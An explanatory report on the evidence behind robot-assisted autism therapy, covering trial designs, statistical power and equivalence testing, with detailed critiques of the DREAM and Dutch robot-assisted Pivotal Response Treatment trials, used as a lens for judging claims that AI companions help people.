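# What robot-assisted autism therapy teaches about evidence that AI companions help people

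## What is robot-assisted autism therapy, and why compare it with AI companions?

Robot-assisted autism therapy is therapy or teaching for autistic people in which a social robot takes part, usually with an adult in the room. A social robot is a physical robot that interacts with people through speech, gesture, gaze or touch. Researchers have worked with such robots since about 2000, mostly with young children, hoping that practice with a robot would help the children deal with people. Millions of people now talk to AI systems for company, and the belief that this helps them often rests on how readily people take to the machine, as the early case for robots did. The robot studies are a useful comparison because roboticists and clinicians have had twenty-five years to find out how much people benefit from a machine they like.

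Autism is a lifelong condition that begins in early development. Clinicians diagnose it from two features: persistent difficulty with social communication and interaction, and restricted or repetitive behaviour, interests or activities. *Building Intelligent Robots for Social Regulation Therapy* (Ramnauth, 2025) describes these features as constant through decades of changing definitions. Autistic people differ greatly. Some speak little or not at all and need daily care, while others live independently and learn they are autistic only as adults. Clinical papers usually use the phrase "children with ASD" (autism spectrum disorder). Many autistic people dislike it because it makes autism sound like an illness, and prefer "autistic", so this report uses "autistic children".

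### A session at the table

DREAM, a European research project, ran a trial at three sites in Romania in 2017 and 2018. *The DREAM Dataset* (Billing, Belpaeme and colleagues, 2020) describes the sessions. A child between three and six sits at a table opposite NAO, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall with movable arms and a synthetic voice. One therapist sits at the side. A second sits behind the child and supervises the robot's software, which tracks the child's gaze and movements using cameras on the table.

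In an imitation game, for example, the robot waves goodbye and its voice asks the child to do the same. If the child waves, the reward is a phrase of praise. If the child does something else, or nothing, the voice suggests another try. After three failed attempts, the therapist helps with a prompt, which is a hint or demonstration that makes the right response easier. The game then moves on to the next gesture. A child who masters one level moves to a harder one, starting with familiar actions with toys, then common gestures, then meaningless movements. The project recorded 3,121 sessions totaling 306 hours, an average of about six minutes per session.

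This pattern is much older than the robots. It comes from applied behaviour analysis, a widely used and much disputed form of autism therapy that breaks a skill into small steps and rewards each correct response. In DREAM, the robot gave the instructions and praise in place of a person. Other projects used robots differently. Kaspar, a child-like robot with a silicone face, has touch sensors that let it react to rough or gentle handling. Ramnauth sorted 304 studies by the robot's role. The robot was an instructor in 205 of them and a playmate in 64, while only 17 used it as a go-between to steer the child towards other people.

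Most children pick up these skills without lessons. Joint attention means sharing attention to something with another person, as when a toddler looks where her father points, or points at a dog and checks that he has seen it. It usually appears between 8 and 14 months, and children build on it when they learn to talk. DREAM trained joint attention by gradually giving fewer cues. At first the robot looked at a picture, pointed and said "look". Later it looked and pointed silently, and at the hardest level it only looked. Imitation is copying what another person does. Turn-taking is acting and then waiting while a partner acts. DREAM taught turn-taking with touchscreen games, such as sorting pictures, and the child earned praise for keeping hands off the screen during the robot's move. More than half of the studies in Ramnauth's collection worked on eye contact, gaze-following or joint attention.

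### Who controls the robot

In these studies, a hidden or nearby person often operates the robot, which seems to the child to act by itself. This is called Wizard-of-Oz control, after the man behind the curtain in the story. The operator watches the child, picks a reply or a gesture, and presses a button. Researchers used this method because a human operator can cope with a child who mumbles or wanders off, and early software could not. In DREAM, the robot was partly autonomous. Software chose its next action from a script, and the second therapist corrected the choice when necessary.

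Ramnauth classed 183 of the 299 studies that gave enough detail as semi-autonomous (a group that includes Wizard-of-Oz set-ups), 100 as fully autonomous, and 16 as non-autonomous. A robot can count as autonomous even if it runs through a fixed routine whatever the child does, because nobody has to intervene. When a person chose the robot's replies, a good result is partly due to that person's skill and doesn't show how the robot would do alone.

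### The reasons for using robots

Dubois-Sage, Jacquet and colleagues (2024), in *People with Autism Spectrum Disorder Could Interact More Easily with a Robot*, selected 50 experiments and collected the reasons researchers have given for expecting robots to help. One is that many autistic children like machines, so they may practise more willingly with a robot. Another is that a robot's face gives far fewer signals at once than a human face, which might make a smile or a glance easier to read. A third is that robots repeat themselves exactly, which may help because autistic people often find uncertainty hard to bear. These reasons support the hope on which the therapy depends, that a child can practise a skill with a robot first and then use it with people.

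The evidence for these hypotheses is patchy. To test whether predictability matters, one team programmed a robot to change its wording, intonation and movements from one session to the next. Children looked at the activity less than with a predictable robot, but other measures of their involvement did not differ. The argument about robots' appeal relies on a theory that autistic people get less reward from social contact. But autistic people report more loneliness than other people do, which would be surprising if company mattered little to them.

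A robot's appeal can also distract children from the task. In some studies, children showed less joint attention with a robot than with a person, possibly because they stared at the robot instead of what it was pointing to. Dubois-Sage and colleagues reviewed studies comparing training by robots with training by people. Results were better with the robot in some studies, no different in others and better with the person in a few. They also replaced the word "preference", which they had used earlier in their review, with "increased interest", because autistic people seem to look more at robots but it is not yet clear that this amounts to a choice.

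### From the first projects to language models

*Technologies as Support Tools for Persons with Autistic Spectrum Disorder*, a 2014 survey, dates the first studies of robot-assisted autism therapy to 1999. In Britain, the AURORA project, led by the computer scientist Kerstin Dautenhahn, tested small mobile robots with autistic children, and later a robot called Kaspar. In those years a team usually had to build its robot before testing it. Duquette and colleagues did this with Tito in 2007, and saw more eye contact with the robot than with a human partner. By 2012, Kim and colleagues could use an existing robot, the dinosaur-shaped Pleo, with 24 children, who talked more with it than with an adult. *The use of the social robot NAO in medical settings* describes both experiments. Also in 2012, *Robots for Use in Autism Research*, by Scassellati, Admoni and Mataric, reviewed a decade of work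 and called autism one of the first applications of socially assistive robots, which help people through social contact.

Large American and European grants and ready-made robots then greatly expanded the field. NAO, Pepper and QTrobot came with software that researchers without an engineering background could use. Ramnauth counted four studies from 2001 to 2004 and 101 from 2017 to 2020. *Robots for Autism Therapy*, by Ramnauth, Shic and Scassellati, covers 304 studies up to 2024. HealthDay's *Robot assisted therapy beneficial for children with autism* (2026) reports that Daniel David, one of DREAM's researchers, and colleagues published two randomised trials, with 69 and 63 children, in December 2025. Research has continued even though Pepper went out of production in 2021 and its maker, which also made NAO, was insolvent by 2025.

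The newest robots use language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. *Echo-Teddy* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a soft toy bear with a cheap computer inside that sends the child's speech to an OpenAI model and plays back the answer. The team interviewed five special education experts about the prototype but did not test it with children. One of the main arguments for scripted robots is that they are predictable, and this does not automatically apply to a bear like this, because a language model words its answers afresh each time.

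### How to tell whether a therapy works

Children develop even without treatment, so a four-year-old who makes more eye contact after three months with a robot might have done so anyway. To account for this, a randomised trial assigns children at random to the treatment or to a control group for comparison. The groups then start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a later difference between them comes from the treatment or from luck.

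A trial's control group determines which question the trial can answer. If the control group gets treatment as usual, meaning the care its members would normally receive, the robot group may do better merely because somebody gave it extra time. An active control group gets similar time and attention without the ingredient being tested. In DREAM, which had an active control, 30 children worked with NAO and 31 did the same tasks with a human partner. *Emerging information technologies across the autism service and prevention continuum*, a 2026 review, describes a trial that compared therapy with a live dog, therapy with a robot dog and no therapy. The live-dog group gained more in emotional attunement and regulation than either of the other groups, though some individuals responded strongly to the robot. Without the live-dog group, the trial could have compared the robot only with no therapy.

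Somebody then has to score the outcome. The Social Responsiveness Scale (SRS), a questionnaire on social behaviour that parents or teachers fill in, has the advantage of drawing on everyday life. But parents who bring a child to a robot every week know which treatment the child is getting, and hope may affect their answers. The Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule, now in its second edition (ADOS-2), is a standard observation scored by a trained clinician, who can be a blinded rater, someone who scores outcomes without knowing which treatment a person received. But the ADOS is a diagnostic tool, and Ramnauth notes that it has only limited sensitivity to short-term change.

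To compare results from different scales, researchers convert them into an effect size, written *d* or *g*: the difference between two groups in units of the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. If SRS scores in a trial have a standard deviation of 25 points and the robot group ends 10 points better off than the control group, *d* is 10/25, or 0.4. (The *g* version adds a correction for small samples.)

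Results from a single sample of children can be misleading, so good papers also report a 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of average effects compatible with the data. Its width depends mainly on the number of participants. With 30 children in each group, the standard error of *d* is roughly the square root of 2/30, or 0.26, and the interval extends about twice that far on either side of the estimate. If a trial of this size finds an effect of 0.4, the interval therefore runs from about −0.1, a slight disadvantage, to 0.9, a large benefit. Halving the width would take four times as many children.

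Pooling trials in a meta-analysis helps less when their results disagree. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, a 2026 meta-analysis, pooled five trials with 151 autistic children and found an average *g* of 0.45 for social and communication skills, with a confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.42, so the average effect could be zero. The prediction interval, the range where we should expect the true effect in a new setting to fall, is even wider, from −1.66 to 2.56. A clinic that bought a robot based on these five trials would have very little idea what effect to expect.

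### AI companions

An AI companion is a conversational AI system offered or used for company, emotional support or friendship. Some apps, such as Replika, are made for this purpose. A general assistant such as ChatGPT becomes a companion when someone turns to it because they have no one else to talk to. Neither kind needs a physical body, and usually no therapist is present.

The comparison with robots is apt partly because the users overlap. Developers and researchers offer AI companions to lonely, old, young and mentally ill people, and to autistic people, whose reported loneliness makes them an obvious audience. These users could benefit more than most people from real help, and would also lose more if a pleasant substitute replaced it.

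Robots and companions also make a good first impression, which complicates measurement. Engagement, meaning how much a person attends to, enjoys or uses the system, is quick to observe. Roboticists time a child's gaze or count the minutes of play, and app makers have a record of every message. But there is no agreed way to measure it. In a separate review of 120 long-term studies of people with robots, Ramnauth found 45 that measured lasting engagement, using methods that ranged from questionnaires to hand-coded video. High engagement in the first weeks may be a novelty effect, a response to something new that fades with familiarity.

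Even lasting engagement would not show whether there is transfer, meaning gains that appear with other people and in other places when the robot or AI is absent. A child can watch the robot NAO for six minutes without a break and still not look where her father points afterwards. *Engagement Is Not Transfer* (2026), a withdrawal study of a consumer robot in the homes of autistic children, makes this distinction in its title.

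## What could the early, small studies show?

Most studies of robot-assisted autism therapy tested a few children for a short time, and very few randomly assigned children to a control group. Such a study can show whether a robot works reliably, whether children tolerate it, and whether it has a very large effect on their behaviour during sessions. With careful repeated measurement, it can also show that the robot changed one child's behaviour. But a trial with a dozen children in each group is very unlikely to detect a modest average benefit.

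### How researchers designed the studies

In their review of 304 studies, Ramnauth and colleagues describe the early work as short, highly structured sessions in laboratories and clinics. According to Ramnauth's dissertation, which covers the same number of studies, most experiments before 2012 consisted of a single session, or two or three at most. Over the whole period, 233 studies took place in a lab or clinic, 52 in schools and nine in homes. Only one of the home studies had a control condition. In about 20 studies, children met the robot repeatedly over several days to several months.

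The dissertation's appendix labels each study's design, most often as an experiment without a randomised control group. About 59 studies are case studies or experiments on single children. Nineteen are labelled as randomised controlled trials, but one of these is the published plan for a trial of the robot Kaspar, and another tested whether infants follow a robot's gaze. That leaves at most 17 trials, or about one study in eighteen.

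Many papers analysed fewer than ten children, sometimes only one, second by second. Ramnauth notes that in robotics "sample size" may refer to the number of robot actions or sessions, because researchers are testing how well the system performs. A thousand recorded glances from one child are a good sample of that child's glances, but a sample of one for judging whether autistic children benefit.

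The small numbers have much to do with who did the research. Two hundred of the studies appeared in technical venues and 64 in clinical ones, only six of them by 2012. Robotics conferences publish short papers and reward new systems, so a team could finish a paper by showing that its robot recognised a child's emotions 85 per cent of the time. A clinician would ask whether the child then played more with other children. Money was also a constraint, since many of the robots cost between $10,000 and $30,000. Manufacturers often stopped supporting them within three to five years, so a team that planned a long trial risked losing support for its robot before the trial ended.

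### Warnings from 2012 to 2019

Two reviews noticed these weaknesses as early as 2012. Diehl, Schmitt and colleagues, in *The clinical use of robots for individuals with Autism Spectrum Disorders*, found that most studies were exploratory, had methodological limitations, and focused on developing technology. Scassellati and colleagues thought robots seemed to improve engagement and bring out new social behaviour. But according to Ramnauth, both reviews criticised the field for tiny samples, missing control groups and minimal follow-up.

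*Autism and social robotics* (2016) objected that earlier reviews had approached the field from the robotics side, and examined the studies' designs from a clinical point of view. In *Are Robots Ready to Deliver Autism Interventions?*, Begum, Serna and Yanco (2016) wrote that the vast majority of studies did not follow any standard research design and that clinicians were unconvinced. They urged roboticists to show that a robot was useful as well as likeable.

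By then some teams were running randomised trials. Robinson, Cottier and Kavanagh (2019), in *Psychosocial Health Interventions by Social Robots*, searched for trials that used a social robot to improve health or well-being and measured people at least twice. They found 27, nine of them with autistic children. Those nine had 6 to 45 participants each, with a median of 24, and a median of four sessions. In one, 27 children played with a robot or an adult for two 80-second periods. Three of the nine trials had some blind scoring. Four had a follow-up, each after only two weeks.

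These totals overstate how many children each comparison involved. In the trial with 45 children, 15 autistic children learned gestures from a NAO robot and 15 waited their turn. The other 15 were not autistic. The next largest trial had three groups of 12. In one study, all 24 children met a robot, an adult and a computer game in turn, a design that needs fewer children because each child serves as their own comparison. No other trial had more than 15 autistic children in a group. All nine together had 213 participants.

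Robinson and colleagues concluded that robots appeared to have positive effects on young autistic people, but that larger samples and longer follow-ups were needed. In 2026, with many more studies available, Ramnauth and colleagues still described the evidence for lasting and generalised benefits as limited.

### What twelve children in a group can detect

Researchers usually call a difference between groups statistically significant if there is less than a 5 per cent chance that luck alone would produce one at least as large. A trial's power is its chance of reaching a significant result when the treatment has a real effect of a given size. Researchers commonly aim for 80 per cent power.

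With 12 children per group, the standard error of the effect size *d* is the square root of 2/12, or 0.41. For samples this small, a difference must be about 2.07 standard errors from zero to be significant, so the observed effect must be at least 0.85. On a questionnaire with a standard deviation of 25 points, that is a gap of 21 points between the groups.

Now suppose the therapy does help, with a true effect of 0.35, or about nine points. If a hundred teams ran this trial, only about 13 would get a significant result, and the other 87 would miss the benefit. Each of the 13 would report an effect of at least 0.85, which is 2.4 times the true effect, and their average would be about 1.1, or three times the true effect. This would happen even if every team were scrupulous, because a trial this small can reach significance only when chance adds a good deal to the real effect.

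A simple rule gives the number of children needed in each group for 80 per cent power:

*n* = 15.7 / *d*²

The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance criterion and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. For an effect of 0.35, the rule gives 128 children per group, which a small correction raises to about 130. A single trial would therefore need about 260 children, more than the total in all nine trials that Robinson and colleagues found.

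| True effect (*d*) | Chance of a significant result with 12 per group | Children needed per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 13% | about 130 |
| 0.5 | 22% | about 64 |
| 0.8 | 47% | about 26 |
| 1.2 | 80% | about 12 |

As the last row shows, small trials are good at detecting very large effects. A robot may well have a very large effect on where a child looks while the robot is moving and talking, so the small studies may be right about questions like that. But it would be very surprising if four sessions had that large an effect on a child's everyday social life.

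Low power also makes it hard to interpret a trial that finds no difference. In a Korean trial, eight boys practised eye contact and reading emotions with robots, and seven practised with a human trainer. The two groups did not differ significantly. But with so few boys, the gap would have had to exceed 1.1 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so the trial could have missed a large advantage for either the robots or the trainer. Robinson and colleagues write that the effects of robots and human trainers were "typically the same" or better with the robot on at least one measure, but finding no significant difference in trials this small is weak evidence that the effects were the same. To show that two treatments are about equally good, researchers need an equivalence trial, which usually takes more participants than an ordinary one.

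### Many measures, and the results nobody publishes

Small trials often measure many things. The Korean team used the ADOS, the SRS and three other standard instruments, several of which have subscales, and also recorded eye contact and the recognition of facial emotions. Collecting so much data is understandable when recruiting each child takes so much work, but every extra measure makes it more likely that at least one will show a benefit by chance.

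If a robot has no effect and a trial compares the groups on ten unrelated measures, the chance that at least one comparison significantly favours the robot is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22 per cent. If the robot instead has a true effect of 0.35 on all ten, a trial with 12 children per group has about a 74 per cent chance of finding at least one significant benefit, and any significant benefit it finds will be exaggerated. Real measures of the same child overlap, so the true chances are somewhat lower. A team can avoid giving itself ten chances at a significant result by naming one main outcome before the trial starts.

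The results that Robinson and colleagues collected fit this pattern. All 27 trials, including those with children in hospital and with older adults, reported some benefit from the robot. But in most of them, the robot made no difference or did worse than the alternative on some measures.

Selective publication can exaggerate effects further. Suppose that, of the hundred imaginary teams, only the 13 with significant results publish. A reader would find 13 papers that agree, with an average effect of about 1.1, and might reasonably conclude that the matter was settled. Nobody knows how many robot trials went unpublished. Robinson and colleagues did not ask researchers for unpublished results, so they could not find out.

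A run of positive papers from small trials is less reassuring than it looks. If robots have a modest effect, most trials with a dozen children per group should find no statistically significant effect on their main measure. When nearly every paper has some positive result, we can't tell from the published papers alone whether the effects are huge, the teams measured many things, or unsuccessful trials went unpublished.

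Reviewers can also judge negative results more harshly than positive ones. Srinivasan and colleagues ran the longest of the nine trials, with 32 sessions over eight weeks. Children who played imitation games with robots showed less spontaneous attention to people than children who sang and moved with a human trainer, and in the later sessions they seemed to enjoy themselves less. Robinson and colleagues discounted this result partly because the two groups did different activities, so the difference might not be due to the robots. That objection is fair, but it applies equally to a Romanian trial that the reviewers counted in favour of robots. In that trial, one group had six two-hour sessions of therapy with a robot called My Keepon and the other had standard care, so the therapy itself, or twelve hours of attention, could explain why the first group did better.

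### What researchers can learn from one child

Some researchers argue that a study does not need many children. Ramnauth calls relying solely on randomised trials a methodological error, because autistic people differ so much that an average can hide what happens to individuals. The alternative is a single-case experiment, in which the researcher measures one child many times.

A child may share toys one day and refuse all contact the next, so one observation before therapy and one after may only compare a bad day with a good one. Single-case experiments address this by measuring repeatedly. The researcher first observes the child several times without the robot, which gives a baseline showing how much the child's behaviour already varies, then introduces the robot and continues observing.

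The researcher can rule out coincidence by starting different children at different times. Suppose three children each start with the robot at a session drawn at random from ten, and each child's biggest jump in eye contact comes at that session. If the robot had no effect, the chance of one such match would be one in ten, and the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. This result is strong evidence of an effect, even with only three children.

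Another method is to take the robot away and see whether the behaviour returns to its old level. This works well for behaviour that depends on the robot's presence, such as talking more while it is in the room, but badly for skills, because a child who has learned a skill should keep it. If eye contact rises with the robot and falls back without it, the robot probably caused the rise, but the child has not learned to make more eye contact without it.

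A single-case experiment can also show that a therapy works without showing that the robot matters. In the smallest of the nine autism trials reviewed by Robinson and colleagues, Huskens and colleagues trained six Dutch boys to ask questions, with either a NAO robot or a human as the trainer, and reported each boy's results separately. The boys asked more questions during training and still did so two weeks later, whichever trainer they had. The training seems to have worked, but these results don't show that a school would gain anything by buying a robot.

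Studies of a few children also can't show how common a benefit is. If three out of three respond, the true response rate could still be as low as about 30 per cent, even if the children were picked at random. In practice, researchers tend to recruit children who are likely to cope with the study. Many of the 59 case and single-subject studies in Ramnauth's collection come from engineering conferences, where a case study may be just a description of how one child reacted.

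Differences between children are a reason for larger trials. Suppose a therapy raises the scores of one child in three by a full standard deviation and does nothing for the rest. The average effect is then about a third of a standard deviation, and a trial needs well over a hundred children per group to detect it. A group of 12 would include four children who respond, on average, but about 18 per cent of such groups would include two or fewer, and another 18 per cent would include six or more. Two honest teams could therefore easily reach opposite conclusions about the same therapy. Finding out which children respond takes even more participants.

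The field has done little of this work. Ramnauth found that most studies recruited children who could talk, sit still and follow instructions, and that none compared results by the severity of autism or by verbal ability. Small controlled studies can at least include children whom other studies leave out. The children in *Using a Socially Assistive Robot to Improve Attention in Children* (2026) had significant autism-related difficulties, and its authors describe the design as rigorously controlled. They acknowledge that the small sample and narrow age range limit how widely the results apply.

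### Feasibility comes first

The other main defence of small studies is that a robot has to work before anyone can test whether it helps. In a family's living room, it has to cope for weeks with poor light, background noise and a child who wanders off, without an engineer present. Recruiting 260 children before trying the robot with five would be wasteful and unfair to the families. Feasibility studies also reveal problems that a report of average effects can hide. In the trial with the 80-second play periods, the researchers excluded six of the 33 children for refusing to do the tasks, which a clinic would want to know before buying a robot.

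This argument justifies small studies as a first step, but it doesn't explain why so few large ones followed. The largest social robot trial that Robinson and colleagues found involved 415 people with dementia in Australian care homes, who spent time with a robot seal called PARO, an ordinary version of the same soft toy, or neither. That trial was easier to run in some ways, since the participants lived together and could use the seal without a therapist. Autistic children are harder to recruit, and most of the robots they used needed an operator.

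A feasibility study is also a poor guide to how large the next trial should be. A team that calculates its sample size from a reported significant effect of 0.85 will conclude that 22 children per group are enough. If the true effect is 0.35, a trial of that size has only about a one in five chance of detecting it. A failure to detect it would look like evidence against the first study, even though the therapy had the same modest effect in both.

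## What happened in the randomised trials?

From 2015 onwards, a few teams ran trials with 20 to 35 autistic children in each group, roughly two or three times the usual number. The robot did about as well as a person in some trials and had a large advantage in others. *Artificial intelligence, autism care, and health equity* (Han, Weng and Xu, 2026) rated the trial evidence for robots as the strongest among AI-based autism interventions, but still called the evidence for such interventions "emerging".

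### The two DREAM trials

*Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder* (David, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) reports the DREAM project's two randomised trials. The first took place in a clinic, with 69 children whose average age was 4.4. They had 12 sessions, two a week, of either robot-assisted or conventional treatment. The second used a simpler, portable set-up for schools and homes, with 63 children whose average age was 5.9, and lasted five sessions. In both trials, David and colleagues found that robot-assisted therapy had outcomes equivalent to those of standard treatment. In the clinic trial, they also found that children were significantly more engaged with the robot.

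A person ran the same games in the clinic trial's control group, which is a good way to isolate the robot's contribution. But that person followed a script that a robot could also follow, so the control group may not have received the best therapy a skilled clinician could offer.

The children also had little therapy of either kind. *The Efficacy of Robot-enhanced Therapy for Children With Autism Spectrum Disorders (DREAM-RCT)*, trials.co's copy of the trial's registration, lists eight planned 45-minute treatment sessions over four weeks. (Assessment visits may account for the other four sessions in the published total.) Billing and colleagues recorded about five hours per child. They write that applied behaviour analysis, the method behind the games, has to be intensive and extensive to be effective, so five hours of either therapy may be too little to help much.

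According to the registration, the trial's three main outcomes were a clinician's ratings of how well the child imitated, shared attention and took turns "with the play partner". The partner was a robot for one group and a person for the other, so the main results for the robot group describe how children behaved with a robot and don't show whether any gains carried over to people. The registration lists the ADOS, in which the child interacts with a human examiner, only among "other" outcomes, along with a questionnaire for parents. Yet in 2020 Billing and colleagues named the ADOS as the measure of the treatment's effect.

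The choice of main outcome also limits blinding. The registered plan was to keep the principal investigator, the research team and the data analyst unaware of each child's treatment. The plan does not separately mention the clinicians who scored the children, and anyone who watches a child copy a robot knows which group that child is in. An ADOS examiner can be blinded, because the assessment doesn't require the robot to be in the room.

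Engagement was a secondary outcome, also rated by a clinician. The Star's *Robots are teaching autistic children social skills and it's actually working* (2026) reports that the researchers judged it by smiling and eye contact. Byford, in *Robot-assisted therapy may help kids with autism*, adds that children seemed less likely to lose interest when the robot was there. This is an advantage if it makes therapy more pleasant. But the more engaged group in this trial learned about as much as the other group, although one of the main arguments for robots is that engaged children learn more. Engagement might still help over a year if it keeps children in therapy they would otherwise abandon, but a trial lasting a few weeks can't show that.

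Equal results would be good news if the robot were cheaper or easier to provide. In the clinic trial, the robot saved no staff because the therapy needed two adults with or without it. The portable version is more promising in this respect, and David and colleagues emphasise its lower cost.

### How to show that two treatments are equivalent

In an equivalence trial, researchers first set a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the groups, usually a 90 per cent interval, which keeps the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence at 5 per cent. If the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin, the treatments count as equivalent.

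With 69 children in two equal groups, the standard error of the effect size *d* is about 0.24, so the 90 per cent interval extends about 0.4 on either side of the estimate. Even if the groups had identical averages, the interval would run from −0.4 to 0.4. A simple comparison of final scores therefore could not have shown equivalence within a margin of 0.3.

If the two treatments really are identical, the number of children needed in each group for an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating it is about

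*n* = 17.1 / *m*²

where *m* is the margin in standard deviations. A margin of 0.5 requires about 69 children in each group, and the clinic trial had 69 altogether. With a simple comparison, it would have had about a one in three chance of success. Researchers can do better by adjusting for each child's starting score. If starting and final scores have a correlation of 0.7, about 35 children per group are enough, which is what DREAM had. So the trial may have been large enough for a margin of half a standard deviation, depending on how the team analysed it.

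The registration describes an equivalence design, but neither it nor David and colleagues' abstract gives a margin, and "equivalent" means little without one. On a questionnaire with a standard deviation of 25 points, for example, a margin of 0.5 standard deviations would let the robot do up to 12 points worse and still count as equivalent.

Half a standard deviation could also be too generous a margin. Suppose the conventional treatment raises scores by 0.35 standard deviations, the modest benefit used as an example earlier. A robot that did nothing would be only 0.35 worse, so the two would count as equivalent in a large enough trial. To rule this out, the margin has to be smaller than the conventional treatment's known benefit. No such benefit has been established for five hours of scripted games.

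### Did both treatments work, or neither?

A trial has assay sensitivity if it can distinguish a treatment that works from one that doesn't. A trial that finds one treatment better than another has demonstrated assay sensitivity. If a trial finds no difference, its assay sensitivity is in doubt. Both treatments may have worked, or neither may have.

Flaws such as a crude rating scale or many missed sessions are a particular problem in an equivalence trial because they can make the groups look more alike, which is the result the researchers hope for. In most trials, the same flaws make the hoped-for benefit harder to find.

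Billing and colleagues report that the clinic trial's team randomised 70 children, but nine did not continue after the initial assessment, some because they were already good at the skills. The published total of 69 seems to include most of these nine. Analysing everyone who was randomised is usually the most honest approach. But children who had no treatment can't show a difference between treatments, so including them makes the groups look more similar. Careful teams therefore also analyse only the children who completed the treatment, and check whether the two analyses agree.

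DREAM had no untreated group. According to The Star, the researchers acknowledge this and would like a future study to include one. Without one, improvement during the trial is hard to interpret. Children may improve through ordinary development, and a child who finds the table, the touchscreen and the examiner strange in the first week may do better a month later because they have become familiar. If both groups improved by the same amount for these reasons, the trial would find the two treatments equivalent.

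The higher engagement in the robot group shows that the trial could detect a difference in engagement, but not that its measures of imitation or joint attention could detect a difference in learning. A third group of children on a waiting list would have helped much more, and those families could have had the therapy afterwards. Strong earlier evidence that the same therapy, in the same amount, beats no treatment would also have helped.

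### The Dutch trial, measure by measure

A Dutch trial did have a third group. In *Pivotal Response Treatment with and without robot-assistance for children with autism*, van den Berk-Smeekens, de Korte and colleagues (2021) studied 73 children aged three to eight at seven outpatient clinics. Pivotal Response Treatment is a form of applied behaviour analysis built around what the child already wants. For example, a child who wants a puzzle piece is encouraged to ask for it and is given the piece as a reward. Parents learn to create such moments at home.

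The team randomly assigned 25 of the children to this therapy, 25 to the same therapy with a NAO robot, and 23 to treatment as usual. Both therapy groups had 20 weekly sessions, 14 of them with parent and child together. In the robot group, NAO took part in the first 15 minutes of each of those 14 sessions, or three and a half hours in total, and the therapist controlled what it did. Treatment as usual included guidance for parents, family therapy, social skills groups and medication, and took about as many hours as the other treatments.

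The two main outcomes were the SRS, filled in by parents and teachers, and a rating of overall improvement by psychiatrists who did not know which group the child was in. The table shows the percentage of families in each group who improved by a set amount, at the end of treatment (week 20) and at follow-up (week 32). On the SRS, for example, a child's score had to fall by more than a quarter to count as improved.

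| Measure and rater | Time | Therapy with robot | Therapy alone | Usual treatment | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRS, parents | End | 28% | 13% | 18% | No |
| SRS, parents | Follow-up | 50% | 12% | 20% | Yes |
| SRS, teachers | End | 43% | 13% | 18% | No (*p* = 0.050) |
| SRS, teachers | Follow-up | 37% | 17% | 22% | No |
| Overall improvement, blinded psychiatrists | End | 67% | 44% | 36% | No |
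| Overall improvement, blinded psychiatrists | Follow-up | 71% | 48% | 45% | No |
| ADOS-2 severity category, blinded clinician | End | 64% | 14% | 22% | Yes |
| Parenting stress, parents | End | 56% | 74% | 67% | No |
| Parenting stress, parents | Follow-up | 63% | 64% | 58% | No |

At the end of treatment, average changes in parents' SRS ratings did not differ significantly between the three groups. Twelve weeks later, parents' ratings had improved more in the robot group than in the group with the same therapy and no robot (*d* = 0.88) and the group with usual treatment (*d* = 0.87). The groups were small, so the confidence interval around 0.88 is wide, from about 0.3 to 1.5. Teachers' average ratings did not differ significantly at either time. The two therapy groups also did not differ in how often children started an exchange without a prompt, which is one of the skills the therapy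 is supposed to teach.

A journalist could defend several different headlines about this trial. The parents' answers at follow-up would support "Four times as many autistic children improve when a robot joins therapy". The teachers' answers would support "Therapy robot makes no significant difference at school", and the ADOS-2 results would support "Blinded examiners confirm benefits of robot therapy". The team's first analysis, which combined the two therapy groups, would support "Autism therapy no better than usual care", because the combined group did not differ significantly from usual treatment on any of these measures.

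The pattern favours the robot group more than a count of significant results suggests. The robot group had the highest percentage on the SRS, the psychiatrists' ratings and the ADOS-2. In the teachers' ratings at the end of treatment, 43 per cent of the robot group improved, compared with 13 per cent of the group without a robot, a difference that narrowly missed significance. A trial of this size could easily miss a moderate benefit, so this result doesn't show that teachers saw none. However, the measures overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent results would be.

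Each of the favourable measures has a weakness. Parents knew whether their child had worked with the robot, and most liked it. In *Adherence and acceptability of a robot-assisted Pivotal Response Treatment protocol for children* (van den Berk-Smeekens, van Dongen-Boomsma and colleagues, 2020), parents rated the robot's added value at 85 out of 100 on average. Enthusiasm alone doesn't easily explain the timing, because one would expect it to be greatest at the end of treatment, not 12 weeks after the robot had gone. Another problem is that families were free to start other treatments during the follow-up period.

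The psychiatrists did not know which group each child was in, but they did not examine the children. They relied on information from each child's coordinating therapist, whom the researchers had told not to reveal the group. The ADOS-2 result comes from direct observation by a blinded clinician, so it is probably the trial's best evidence that the children in the robot group improved more. However, it was a secondary outcome, and the team counted how many children moved to a lower severity category. This counts a child who starts near a boundary and improves slightly, but can miss the same improvement in a child who starts mid-category. The team did not repeat the ADOS-2 at follow-up, so there is no blinded observation to confirm the difference that parents reported then.

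It is also unclear how the robot would have produced a lasting benefit. The therapy depends on parents using its techniques at home, and at the end of treatment the researchers scored videos of parents playing with their children. Parents in the robot group applied the techniques correctly 20 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent in the group without a robot, so better technique probably wasn't what helped their children. Perhaps these parents had less practice, since the robot took up the first third of most sessions.

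### One robot, one therapist

The most serious problem with the Dutch trial is that only one of its thirteen therapists learned to control the robot. She was Iris van den Berk-Smeekens, one of the study's two lead authors. Every child in the robot group therefore had her as their therapist, so the results can't separate her effect from the robot's.

Therapists differ in how much they help their clients. If these differences account for 5 per cent of the variation in children's outcomes, the standard deviation between therapists is the square root of 0.05, or about 0.22 on the scale of *d*. A therapist two standard deviations better than average would then improve a whole group's results by about 0.45, half of the advantage that parents reported. Ordinary differences between therapists would probably not explain all of that advantage, but a researcher who has spent years developing a robot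 therapy may bring unusual skill or energy to the sessions.

Blinding raters keeps their hopes from influencing the scores, but it can't separate the robot's effect from the therapist's. If children in the robot group improved more because their therapist was excellent, a blinded rater would record that improvement, and readers would wrongly attribute it to the robot. Van den Berk-Smeekens and colleagues acknowledge that using a single therapist may have caused bias, and they recommend training more therapists. If each of several therapists treated some children with the robot and some without it, differences between therapists would largely cancel out.

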